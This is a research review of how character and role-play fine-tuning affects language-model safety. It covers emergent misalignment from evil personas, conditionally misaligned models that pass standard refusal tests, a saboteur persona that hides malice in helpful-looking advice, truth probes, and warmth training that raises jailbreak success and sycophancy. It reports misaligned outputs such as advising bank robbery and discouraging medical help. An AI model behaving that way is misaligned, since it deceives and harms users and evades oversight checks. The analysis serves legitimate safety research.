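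Su and colleagues' test with 100 harmful requests comes closer to measuring actual harm. They put each request in a context that suited the character's attitude, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer would really help someone do harm.

| Trained character | Attack success rate, Llama | Attack success rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 76% | 81% |
| Hallucinating | 72% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 56% | 45% |

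The original models gave such answers to at most 1% of the same requests, so the contexts alone had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues' refusal rates count a villain's bluster as a failure, so they could overstate how often the models give harmful answers. Su and colleagues' test doesn't count bluster, and the evil models still failed on most requests.

With 100 requests, each rate has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, so the rates for the evil and hallucinating models can't be told apart. The gap between the evil and sycophantic models is probably real on both Llama and Qwen. The order differs from that of the trait scores, where sycophancy ranked well above evil.

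The hallucinating models' rates of harmful answers may overstate the danger, because the judge looked for harmful content without checking whether it would work. A model that recommends enchanted copper for a sore ankle may be no more reliable about explosives, in which case many of its "successful" answers would fail in practice. The evil character's training answers are roughly accurate, so its harmful answers are more worrying at a similar rate.

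The sycophantic result is the most relevant to ordinary role-play, because that character's example answer contains no harmful advice. Even so, models trained on such answers apparently helped with about half of the requests. Sycophancy is a special case, however, because a character who agrees with everything has an obvious reason to comply, like the obedient persona Qi and colleagues invented.

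Each character had its own kind of context, so part of the difference in results between the evil and sycophantic characters could come from the wording of the requests.

The table doesn't include a model trained on correct advice in a normal voice. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals, and 9,000 updates is a lot of fine-tuning. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the sycophantic models' 45% or 56% comes from the sycophancy.

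### Evil answers and incorrect advice

Su and colleagues trained one kind of model without a character, using incorrect advice from the OpenAI study as training data. With both Llama and Qwen, this model scored close to zero for misalignment and for the evil trait, while the evil models scored far higher on both. The researchers conclude that character drives emergent misalignment much more than errors do.

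The near-zero result is surprising because Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, under almost the same definition, by training it on incorrect advice. This happened with every subject they tested, including all three that Su and colleagues used. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model's suggestions to a user who needed money quickly included robbing a bank. Li and colleagues also made open models misaligned by training them on bad medical advice, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o.

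An average score can hide a small share of very bad answers. Li and colleagues' version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. If each of those answers scored 100 and every other answer scored 0, the average would be about 4.5, which would look negligible next to an openly evil model's score. The choice of test questions also affects the results. Wang and colleagues chose 44 questions that might bring out misaligned behaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

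Even if the near-zero score is right, the comparison doesn't isolate the character's contribution. The misalignment score measures open malice, which the evil answers contain and the incorrect answers don't. A large gap is therefore unsurprising, because only the evil model was trained on the behaviour being tested.

To isolate the character's effect, researchers would need to train a model on sound advice given in an evil voice, as when RoleBench's Hannibal Lecter counts the fruits correctly. If that model also became misaligned, the evil voice would be enough to cause misalignment. If it didn't, the harmful advice would be the main cause, and most of RoleBench's villain data would look less dangerous.

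Su and colleagues report the misalignment score only for the evil character. They refer readers to an appendix for the sycophantic and hallucinating characters, but the scores aren't there. It is therefore unknown whether the models trained on those two characters ever showed an intent to harm anyone in ordinary conversation.

### Exam results stay the same

Su and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from science to the humanities. The models trained on incorrect advice got worse across subjects, but the evil models scored almost exactly as well as the originals. A developer who checked only MMLU scores would therefore miss that the evil models had become malicious.

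The researchers take the unchanged scores as evidence that evil training alters a model's disposition and leaves its knowledge intact. That is plausible for the evil character, but the contrast may have a simpler explanation in the training data. The incorrect-advice set contains thousands of wrong answers. The evil set, judging by the ankle example, contains mostly correct facts with malicious advice attached, so training on it is less likely to lower exam scores. The hallucinating character would be a good check, since its answers are both in character and false, but Su and colleagues don't report its MMLU results.

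MMLU also doesn't measure how well a model can simulate distinct characters, which matters to anyone building role-play products. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages this ability, so that different personas become less distinct. A model could keep all the knowledge that MMLU tests and still get worse at role-play.

### A changed personality or a local habit

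According to Su and colleagues, fine-tuning changes a hidden disposition, which they call character, and this disposition shapes the model's answers on every subject. If they are right, a model trained on a villain's remarks about one subject should also answer like a villain on all the others.

Li and colleagues dispute this kind of explanation. They measured how far each test question was from the harmful training data before any fine-tuning took place. The original model turns every question into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. If $x$ is the list for a test question and $\mu$ is the average list for the training questions, the distance is

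$$d = 1 - \frac{x \cdot \mu}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert \mu\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were. The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness fell without exception as distance grew.

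That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, and both choices raise the figure. However, the pattern appeared across many layers, and the models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning.

A model that had switched to an evil personality should be about equally evil at any distance. Li and colleagues found something like this when they only told models to be evil. The correlation between evilness and distance averaged −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 after the same models were trained on insecure code. Olmo was the exception, as its evilness fell with distance about as strongly under the instruction (−0.66) as after training (−0.65).

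The format of the data also had a large effect. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, training on the rewritten data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Su and colleagues' experiment moved from health to careers to cars, which is a small change because in all three subjects a user asks for practical advice and gets a paragraph in reply. A character that persists across these subjects might still fade when the user wants a spreadsheet formula.

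However, Li and colleagues trained on bad advice and insecure code, not on answers from an openly evil character, so they haven't shown that the evil behavior of Su and colleagues' models would fade in the same way. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) supports a position between the two. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets produced different kinds of personas depending on the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any bad data activates the same evil character. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from inside the models is only correlational. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) later reported a causal role for one such persona in Qwen2.5 models in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

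### Characters that a standard test misses

Su and colleagues also trained models to behave normally in most conversations and take on a character only in certain contexts. In ordinary conditions, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, so they would have passed a standard refusal test. In the contexts tied to the character, they often gave usable harmful answers.

Su and colleagues deliberately built in this behaviour, but it can also arise by accident. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used up to 10,000 harmless examples. Their models looked safe on the usual questions but still misbehaved when the conversation resembled the harmful training data. The result was similar when they mixed harmless examples into the data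 from the start.

This matters for role-play because a villain's lines usually reach a model mixed with much more harmless text. A model trained on that mix could refuse every plain request in AdvBench but comply with a harmful one during a scene that resembles the villain's dialogue. Tang and colleagues suspected that questions touching on a villain's own story could have this effect. To find out whether a character model is safe, a developer has to test it both on plain requests and in the scenes its users will play.

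### From caricature to character

Malice is the only trait of Su and colleagues' evil assistant, and all 6,000 of its training answers are malicious toward the user. Many film villains are courteous to people they have no reason to hurt, so a model trained on one of them learns when the character is cruel as well as how. It may therefore learn to be cruel in fewer situations than a model trained on the evil assistant's answers.

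All the models were also trained with SFT alone, and the choice of method may matter a good deal. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares training methods on harmless data and finds clear increases in misalignment with SFT and DPO once the data reach 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. ORPO, and training with a KL penalty like SaRFT's, produced no statistically significant drift in the model's persona at any data size. If the ankle example is typical in length, Su and colleagues' evil answers come to about 600,000 tokens per subject, which is enough for the choice of method to matter. *Context Awareness*, a study posted on an online forum, suggests that training on a character can even be protective when it covers varied situations and includes the character's reflection on its own behaviour.

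The larger difference from ordinary role-play training is that the evil character's answers are themselves harmful, such as telling a person in pain not to get help. Most RoleBench dialogue is harmless, so Su and colleagues' results can't isolate the effect of a villain's voice. Their sycophantic character is the closest match to RoleBench, and it did the least damage of the three.

Scripts and novels contain cruelty but aren't written as questions and answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content turned into synthetic questions and answers did. Original film scripts have harsher content than RoleBench, which is mostly harmless but uses the riskier question-and-answer format. Because the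 scripts aren't in that format, training on them might do less damage than the villains' language suggests, at least to a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. It is less clear whether the model's refusals would be unaffected, since even harmless data can weaken them.

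## Whether character training changes what a model holds true

A model that refuses less often after character training may have adopted the character's beliefs, or it may only be playing the part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested for this difference by examining the internal representations of two models. After ordinary character fine-tuning, the models still represented most of the character's false beliefs as false and usually gave them up when challenged. Training on harmful advice changed the models more, and a deeper kind of character training had an intermediate effect. The study didn't measure refusals, which can fall without any change in what a model represents as true.

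### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers in its internal representation of a text) and learns to tell from them whether a sentence is true. If $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the sentence, the probe calculates

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant, both learned from examples. The weights define a "truth direction": the further the activations lie along it, the more likely the probe is to classify the sentence as true. Training the probe doesn't alter the model.

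Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on simple factual statements, 800 true and 800 false. They rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Suppose false statements have an average raw score of −3, true ones +3, and a claim about the aether −2.4. The claim's rescaled score is $0.6/6 = 0.1$. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.15, the "lift" is 0.05, a twentieth of the distance between the false and true averages. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so they trained a new probe for every fine-tuned model.

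### Darwin and the aether

The study covers ten historical people, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five figures typical of their time, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar subjects that the character would have rejected. One that Darwin would have accepted is that light travels through a luminiferous aether. Both sets should score higher if training only made a model worse at telling truth from falsehood, but only the accepted set should score higher if the model took on the character's outlook.

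The researchers used Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in most role-play studies. For ordinary character fine-tuning, they ran SFT with LoRA for three passes over 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character. This made 900 training examples, compared with about 1,700 for each single-character model trained on RoleBench, and was enough for Llama to answer in character on 98.4% of questions about its identity.

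For comparison, other copies were trained on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. The Llama copies gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, and the Qwen copies to 10%.

They also tested whether the models acted on the false claims. In the challenge test, they wrote a claim into the conversation as the model's own previous answer, then told the model that many experts disagree and asked if it was sure. In the reasoning test, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true.

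### Open Character Training

Open Character Training aims to change the assistant itself, so that the character becomes the model's normal way of answering. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the method as an open version of the character training that AI companies do privately. It has three stages:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements about how the character behaves.
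2. A larger model answers questions with the constitution in its instructions, and the model in training answers the same questions without it. DPO then trains the second model to prefer the in-character answers.
3. The model writes about itself in its new character, for example as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on 12,000 of these texts reinforces the character.

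Maiya and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using eleven personas that included a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving assistant. To test how deep the change went, they told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. On average, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given only a role prompt. In another test, the original model answered first and the trained model continued. A classifier recognised the persona in Llama's continuations with a score of 0.95 after all three stages, and 0.79 when training left out the self-written texts.

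One of the eleven personas is deliberately misaligned, a saboteur that hides malice in advice that looks helpful. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 53.9% with this persona, but only by about two points with the loving persona. The researchers point out that the saboteur's constitution calls for misleading information, so many of its training answers were subtly wrong. Qwen's MMLU score barely changed with the saboteur persona (74.1% to 73.5%), which suggests that the model's knowledge was largely intact.

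When a model trained to play a saboteur answers wrongly, an exam score can't show whether it is lying or doesn't know the right answer. A truth probe might, but Sturgeon and colleagues applied Open Character Training only to their historical figures. Maiya and colleagues didn't measure refusal rates, but they give one example in which five personas each decline in their own style to say where to buy steroids.

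### Character fine-tuning moved the probe least

The table compares the three kinds of training. For the character models, the lift and the two behavioural tests use the character's false beliefs. For the models trained on bad medical advice, the lift uses statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the behavioural tests cover a wider range of false claims.

| Training | Lift, Llama | Lift, Qwen | Stood by claim, Llama | Stood by claim, Qwen | Reasoned from claim, Llama |
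|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character SFT | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 17% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 42% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% | 82% |

Ordinary character fine-tuning seems to teach a model to act out a character's beliefs without holding them true. When challenged, the Llama models often withdrew the character's false claims while still speaking in character. A model playing Darwin, for example, could give up the aether and still speak as Darwin. The models stood by 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, so they weren't simply giving in to every objection.

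Open Character Training produced much stronger commitment. It also made Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that the character's era would have rejected. The effect was selective, because these models stood by only 13.5% of the false claims that the character would have rejected.

Its lift in the table isn't quite comparable with the others, however. The lift matches the difference between how far accepted and rejected falsehoods moved, and the Llama figure comes from layer 30, while the medical advice figure comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the difference on Llama was 0.20, so the method came closer to emergent misalignment on that model than the table suggests.

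Training on bad medical advice changed how the models scored statements that had nothing to do with medicine. But the lifts of 0.28 and 0.15 come from the two categories, out of thirteen, that rose most. Averaged over all thirteen, the lift was 0.11 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen, which is no higher than Qwen's lift from character fine-tuning. The evidence that emergent misalignment broadly changes what a model holds true is therefore stronger for Llama, the larger model.

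The behavioural results for these models are also hard to interpret, because the models stood by false claims in every category, including claims such as Paris being the capital of Germany. In an appendix, Sturgeon and colleagues call this a general rigidity that isn't specific to misalignment. A model's refusal to give up a false claim about geography is weak evidence about its morals.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between training on a character and training on bad advice. Llama's lift was 0.17 after training on 7,049 answers from Ada Lovelace and 0.44 after training on the same number of medical examples. But the main results give a lift of only 0.28 for medical training of the same size. If the same recipe can produce results 0.16 apart, the gap of 0.07 between character SFT and Open Character Training on Llama is weak evidence on its own. The large gap in how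 often the models stood by their claims is stronger evidence.

The researchers also argue that emergent misalignment differs in kind from role-play because it rotates the truth direction. They measure the rotation with cosine similarity, where 1 means no rotation, and contrast 0.58 after training on bad medical advice with 0.97 after character SFT. But these two figures come from different layers. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 for character SFT and 0.40 for Open Character Training. A model trained to be Darwin's contemporary can therefore show more rotation than a misaligned one, so rotation doesn't reliably indicate danger.

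### What the probe may detect instead of truth

A probe learns whatever feature best separates its true examples from its false ones, and that feature might not be truth. Safety-trained models usually give true answers, so true statements also tend to be more probable and more consistent with the model's instructions. A probe could learn either of those properties and still score well on ordinary facts.

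To test for this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built examples in which truth conflicts with the other property. In one set, only the incorrect answer to a sum is in the kind of bracket the instructions specify. They tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, and each failed at least one such test. Many also failed on answers from characters such as a flat-earther, particularly when the true and false answers were given under the same role prompt.

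Any single probe reading is weaker evidence if the probe responds partly to how probable a statement is. Training a model to talk like Darwin could then raise the probe's scores on Darwin's claims just because those claims had become more probable to the model. In that case, the small increase after character SFT would overstate any change in what the model represents as true.

von Klinski and colleagues also note that Sturgeon and colleagues presented the statements as if a user had written them, so the probe read the model's reaction to a claim it might never have made. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn. Their best support comes from combining the probe with behaviour: the character SFT models stood by about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of claims with high ones. The correlation is weak (0.21), but the two measures at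 least agree in direction.

### A shift towards a darker character

Truth probes show whether training changed what a model holds true, but villains and heroes differ mainly in what they want. Two accounts explain emergent misalignment in terms of the characters a model can play. One is that harmful training strengthens a dark character the model already learned from the internet, and the other is that it damages the model's ability to keep characters separate.

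Wang and colleagues found evidence for a dark character in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a small number of active "features", each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on incorrect advice. They then "steered" the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction $d$ to its activations:

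$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in misaligned models made them less misaligned. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

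Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas no fine-tuned model in the study exceeded 35%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and repeatedly found stories about villainous characters. Only a fifth of the features they had chosen as plausible causes produced misalignment when strengthened.

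These experiments show that a dark feature can cause harmful answers. But some of the misaligned models in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* gave harmful answers and still identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A deceitful villain might also claim to be aligned, so this result complicates the account but doesn't refute it.

### Weaker boundaries between characters

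*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* gives the other account. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each of four large models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. They asked every copy to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and to answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every item ten times.

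The models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Their answers also became less consistent. The measure of consistency is

$$R = \frac{1}{\text{average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers}},$$

and it fell by 75% on average, which corresponds to roughly four times as much variation. But secure code alone lowered it by 60%, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

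A third measure, susceptibility, is the spread of the characters' average answers. It rose by 70% after fine-tuning on insecure code, although one would expect the answers to become more alike if the characters had collapsed and the model could no longer tell them apart. Extreme answers explain the rise, because they make the characters cruder but move their averages further apart. For example, two characters who answer 2 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0.5, which rises to 2.5 if they answer 0 and 5 instead.

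Activations provide more direct evidence. The researchers ran 1,000 role prompts through Qwen3-235B and estimated how many independent directions its activations varied along. In the final layer, the estimate was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning than in the original model, a decline about seven points larger than training on secure code caused. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra decline was only half a point, so any collapse was small and mostly near the model's output.

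The questionnaire results are also evidence that the models did not simply move towards a darker character. When the researchers told three of the original models to play cruel characters, such as a vengeful prison guard, the models gave low scores to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code kept those scores high and raised most of the others. They answered more like someone who agrees strongly with everything than like a prison guard. The researchers acknowledge that a darker character and a stronger tendency to agree could still occur together.

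### Predictions for a fictional villain

Neither team trained a model on a villain from fiction, so what follows extends their accounts to a case they didn't test.

If the dark-character account is right, a villain is close to the worst character to train on, because the toxic persona feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and a villain's dialogue consists of them. Training on Freddy Krueger should strengthen the feature even though most of his RoleBench answers are harmless, and training on Stephen Hawking should not. The Freddy Krueger model might then give malicious answers when nobody has asked it to play him. Suppressing the feature should restore some of the model's refusals.

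The change could also be hard to notice. Wang and colleagues saw the feature's activity rise substantially when only 5% of the training data was malicious code or bad health advice, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Training on a villain's answers might have a similar effect if a few were cruel and the rest harmless.

The collapse account predicts a smaller difference between training on villains and training on heroes. Even training on secure code made characters much less consistent, so training on a polite character's dialogue might too. The effect should be clearest when the model plays other roles. For example, a model trained on Gaston and then told to play Hawking should play him more crudely and less consistently, and might make him boast. The model could also refuse fewer harmful requests, because refusing them is part of the assistant's own character, and weaker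 boundaries between characters might let Gaston's habit of always answering carry over into it. This last step is speculative, as the study didn't test refusals.

Asking the Gaston model to play Hawking would help distinguish the two accounts. If training had only made the default assistant darker, the model should still play Hawking about as well as before. The result would matter most to developers who use one model for many characters, since training it on a villain could make it play the others worse.

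Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a few fictional villains as controls, including Saruman, HAL 9000 and GLaDOS. Probes retrained on these models and 27 others found nearly the same truth direction as in the original model. This is mild evidence that training a model to play a villain doesn't disrupt its factual knowledge more than training it to play Darwin does. But the statements used for fictional characters were about what is true in their stories, so the probes didn't test whether the Saruman model had come to represent tyranny as good.

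### Refusals can fall while the probe stays still

A request for help with a poisoning is neither true nor false, so a model can comply without holding a false belief. A model that represents "bleach is poisonous" as true can warn a user or help him hurt someone, and its accurate knowledge makes the help more dangerous. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate.

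*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal in chat models depends on one direction in their activations. Harmful prompts also activate this direction in base models, before any training to refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without having learned to refuse it, and fine-tuning might stop a model from refusing harmful requests without changing how it represents them.

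*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) shows how fragile that connection can be. When the researchers left out the few formatting markers that normally come between the user's message and a chat model's answer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The weights were identical, so the model had the same knowledge and had learned no character. The 37-point fall is larger than the average 22-point loss that Zhao and colleagues found after fully fine-tuning the same model on ten characters, though the two studies used different requests.

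The same study finds that activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the markers cluster by whether the model will refuse it. A probe for harmfulness would therefore be more relevant to character models than a probe for truth, but it could also miss the problem, because a pirate model might recognise a harmful request as clearly as the original model did and still answer it.

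Wang and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had no safety training and had learned to answer every query. Its misalignment score was 7%, mostly from a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it showed no general malice. A character model could similarly explain how to make a bomb to anyone who asked, even if it had no villainous outlook and a truth probe gave steady readings.

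## Warm, disagreeable and cautious personas

A pleasant character isn't necessarily a safe one if a model can stop refusing without taking on a villain's outlook. Training five models to be warmer made them agree with users' mistakes more often, but they refused harmful requests about as often as before. In another study, warmth training made two models easier to jailbreak and two harder. Two other teams each greatly reduced successful attacks on most of the models they tried by training them towards good character, though some of the benefit probably came from something else.

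### What warmth training changes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and had every chatbot answer rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

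The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. In one example, a sad user says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control that most role-play studies lack, training three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes, although the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

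On AdvBench, the warm models refused about as many harmful requests as the originals, so a model can become more likely to agree with a false belief without becoming more likely to help with a crime. The training data may explain this. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), describes a sample drawn equally from six types of exchange, one of which was refusals. The warm models were therefore trained on refusals in a friendly voice, whereas RoleBench contains no refusals.

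### Disagreeable users and calm answers

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) argues that warmth training weakens refusals, and that better training data can prevent this. Agreeableness is one of the "Big Five" personality traits, and people who score low on it tend to be blunt, sceptical and hard to pressure.

In this method, the user has the disagreeable persona, so the model never learns to play a disagreeable character. GPT-4o rewrote each user message to sound blunt and sceptical while making the same request, then rewrote the answer to be warm and calming. Generic warmth training, which copies Ibrahim and colleagues' method, rewrites only the answers. Cheung and Yang reason that a model learns warmth and compliance as a pair because they usually occur together in friendly conversations. Conversations with a difficult user give the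 model examples of staying warm without giving in.

The study trained four models on about 3,000 rewritten exchanges and tested them with 300 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates. "User-only" means that only the user's messages were rewritten.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.00% | 95.67% | 40.33% | 60.67% |
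| Generic warmth | 51.67% | 56.33% | 49.00% | 36.00% |
| User-only | 18.00% | 22.33% | 35.67% | 32.33% |
| Proposed method | 42.33% | 27.67% | 41.33% | 26.67% |

Llama's improvement is little evidence about preserving safety, because the starting model had almost no safety to lose. Cheung and Yang describe its safety training as "minimal" and leave "Instruct" out of its name, though they include it in Qwen's and Mistral's full names, so it is almost certainly the base model. Training a base model on a chatbot's answers can teach it to refuse for the first time.

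The rates ranged from 38% to 96% before warmth training and from 36% to 56% after it. The two safest models became less safe and the other two became safer. One would expect this if the training pulled all four towards the level of refusal in the data, whatever the tone of the answers.

The proposed method had a lower attack success rate than generic warmth training on every model. On SmolLM3 and Qwen, where warmth training had reduced safety, it prevented 68% and 88% of the loss. But only the difference on Llama is statistically significant after Cheung and Yang correct for making four comparisons. On a second set of 265 prompts, Qwen gave harmful responses more often with the proposed method (37.74%) than with generic warmth training (32.08%), although Cheung and Yang claim an improvement on all four models.

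### Why rewriting only the user worked better

The user-only version was safer than the full method on three of the four models. The gap on SmolLM3 is far too large to be sampling error. The other three gaps, including the one on Mistral, where the full method was safer, are each about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance.

Adding the calming answers raised SmolLM3's attack success rate by 24 points and did not make the model warmer. Cheung and Yang measure warmth by how much more likely a text is to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said", and SmolLM3 scored 0.036 both with and without the calming answers. These results conflict with their explanation that the blunt user breaks the link between warmth and compliance, and that the calming answers then make the model warm again without restoring the link. If that were so, the answers should have made SmolLM3 warmer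 with little loss of safety.

It's also unclear whether the user's bluntness has any effect, because Cheung and Yang didn't train a model on the original dialogues, with neither side rewritten. The answers in the user-only data are a chatbot's own, and training on them might have worked just as well if the users had been polite.

Refusals in the data may also explain the result. GPT-4o's instructions for writing the calming answers included a direction to refuse harmful requests when needed, but the generic warmth instructions did not. Cheung and Yang write that their source data contain no explicit refusals. But they balanced their sample by type of question, and if they used Ibrahim and colleagues' six types, about a sixth of the exchanges were refusals.

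They looked for the proposed link inside the models as well, by estimating one direction in the activations for warmth and another for compliance. If warmth training ties the two together, their cosine similarity should rise. It fell on all four models, including the two that became easier to jailbreak. After training, most of the values were between 0.017 and 0.037. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about

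$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

which is 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between 0.029 for generic warmth and 0.026 for the proposed method on that model is therefore too small to support the explanation. Cheung and Yang themselves call this evidence exploratory.

### How far to trust the warmth results

Cheung and Yang count an answer as a refusal if it contains one of about 30 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This is a poor test for a warm model, which might write "I'm sorry you're having such a hard week" and then help with the harmful request, or might decline kindly without using any of the phrases.

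The sample answers suggest that some of the measured safety comes from unhelpful answers. When a user asks for instructions to hurt someone, the proposed model responds that it isn't sure what he means and would be happy to help if he explained. In a longer conversation about a security tool, it repeats a general description of the tool at every turn, even when the question is harmless. The study doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

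Another experiment trained the models on mental-health conversations. This time, warmth training made SmolLM3 safer, lowering its attack success rate from 39.33% to 25.00%. The original Qwen model's rate was 51.00%, up from 40.33% earlier, although it hadn't been retrained and the researchers report generating answers without randomness. This unexplained difference of nearly 11 points is larger than the 8.67-point increase they attribute to warmth training on Qwen.

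Training the same models on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about feelings, gives stronger evidence that pleasant data can make models less safe. Attack success rose from 40.00% to 75.00% on Qwen, from 59.67% to 88.33% on Mistral and from 36.67% to 59.00% on SmolLM3. Some of the increase could also come from the scoring, because a chatty reply such as "Oh no, what happened?" contains no refusal phrase. Training on ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations, raised Qwen's rate by only 15 points and lowered Mistral's by 15, so empathy alone doesn't predict the result.

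The strength of the training may explain why the two teams disagree about refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for their open models and tested them after two passes. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times higher and trained for up to five passes. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates generally make fine-tuned models more harmful, so lighter warmth training may preserve refusals that stronger training removes. Cheung and Yang have no cold-style control, so they can't tell how much of any drop in refusals comes from the warmth.

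### A kind character as protection

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to make models safer by training them to be a good person. Their method, Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning (SSRFT), starts from a description of a fictional character who is honest, kind, polite and competent at almost any task. They collected about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answer them as this character. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations. For example, a question about making friends became one about a party given by new neighbours.

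The researchers added 240 harmful requests to the training data, which the character declines for moral reasons. The comparison models learned from ordinary conversations and from plain refusals of the same 240 requests, with almost exactly the same amount of text. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five tests, which include plain harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Model | Original | Plain refusals | SSRFT |
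|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B (base) | 73.55% | 7.68% | 1.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 65.84% | 15.31% | 8.69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 55.57% | 14.05% | 14.41% |
| LRC-4B (base) | 37.19% | 22.20% | 18.83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.08% | 20.59% | 21.94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.50% | 0.90% | 3.53% |

SSRFT beat plain refusals on three of the four base models but on neither of the two instruction-tuned models. Developers usually build character products on instruction-tuned models, so those two results matter most to them.

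Pang and colleagues compared training with prompting on only one model, LRC-4B. A role prompt containing the same description of the kind character lowered its attack success rate from 37.19% to 33.03%, and SSRFT lowered it to 18.83%. Most of SSRFT's advantage over the prompt comes from learning to refuse, since training on plain refusals, with no character, lowered the rate to 22.20%, which is 82% of SSRFT's reduction from 37.19%.

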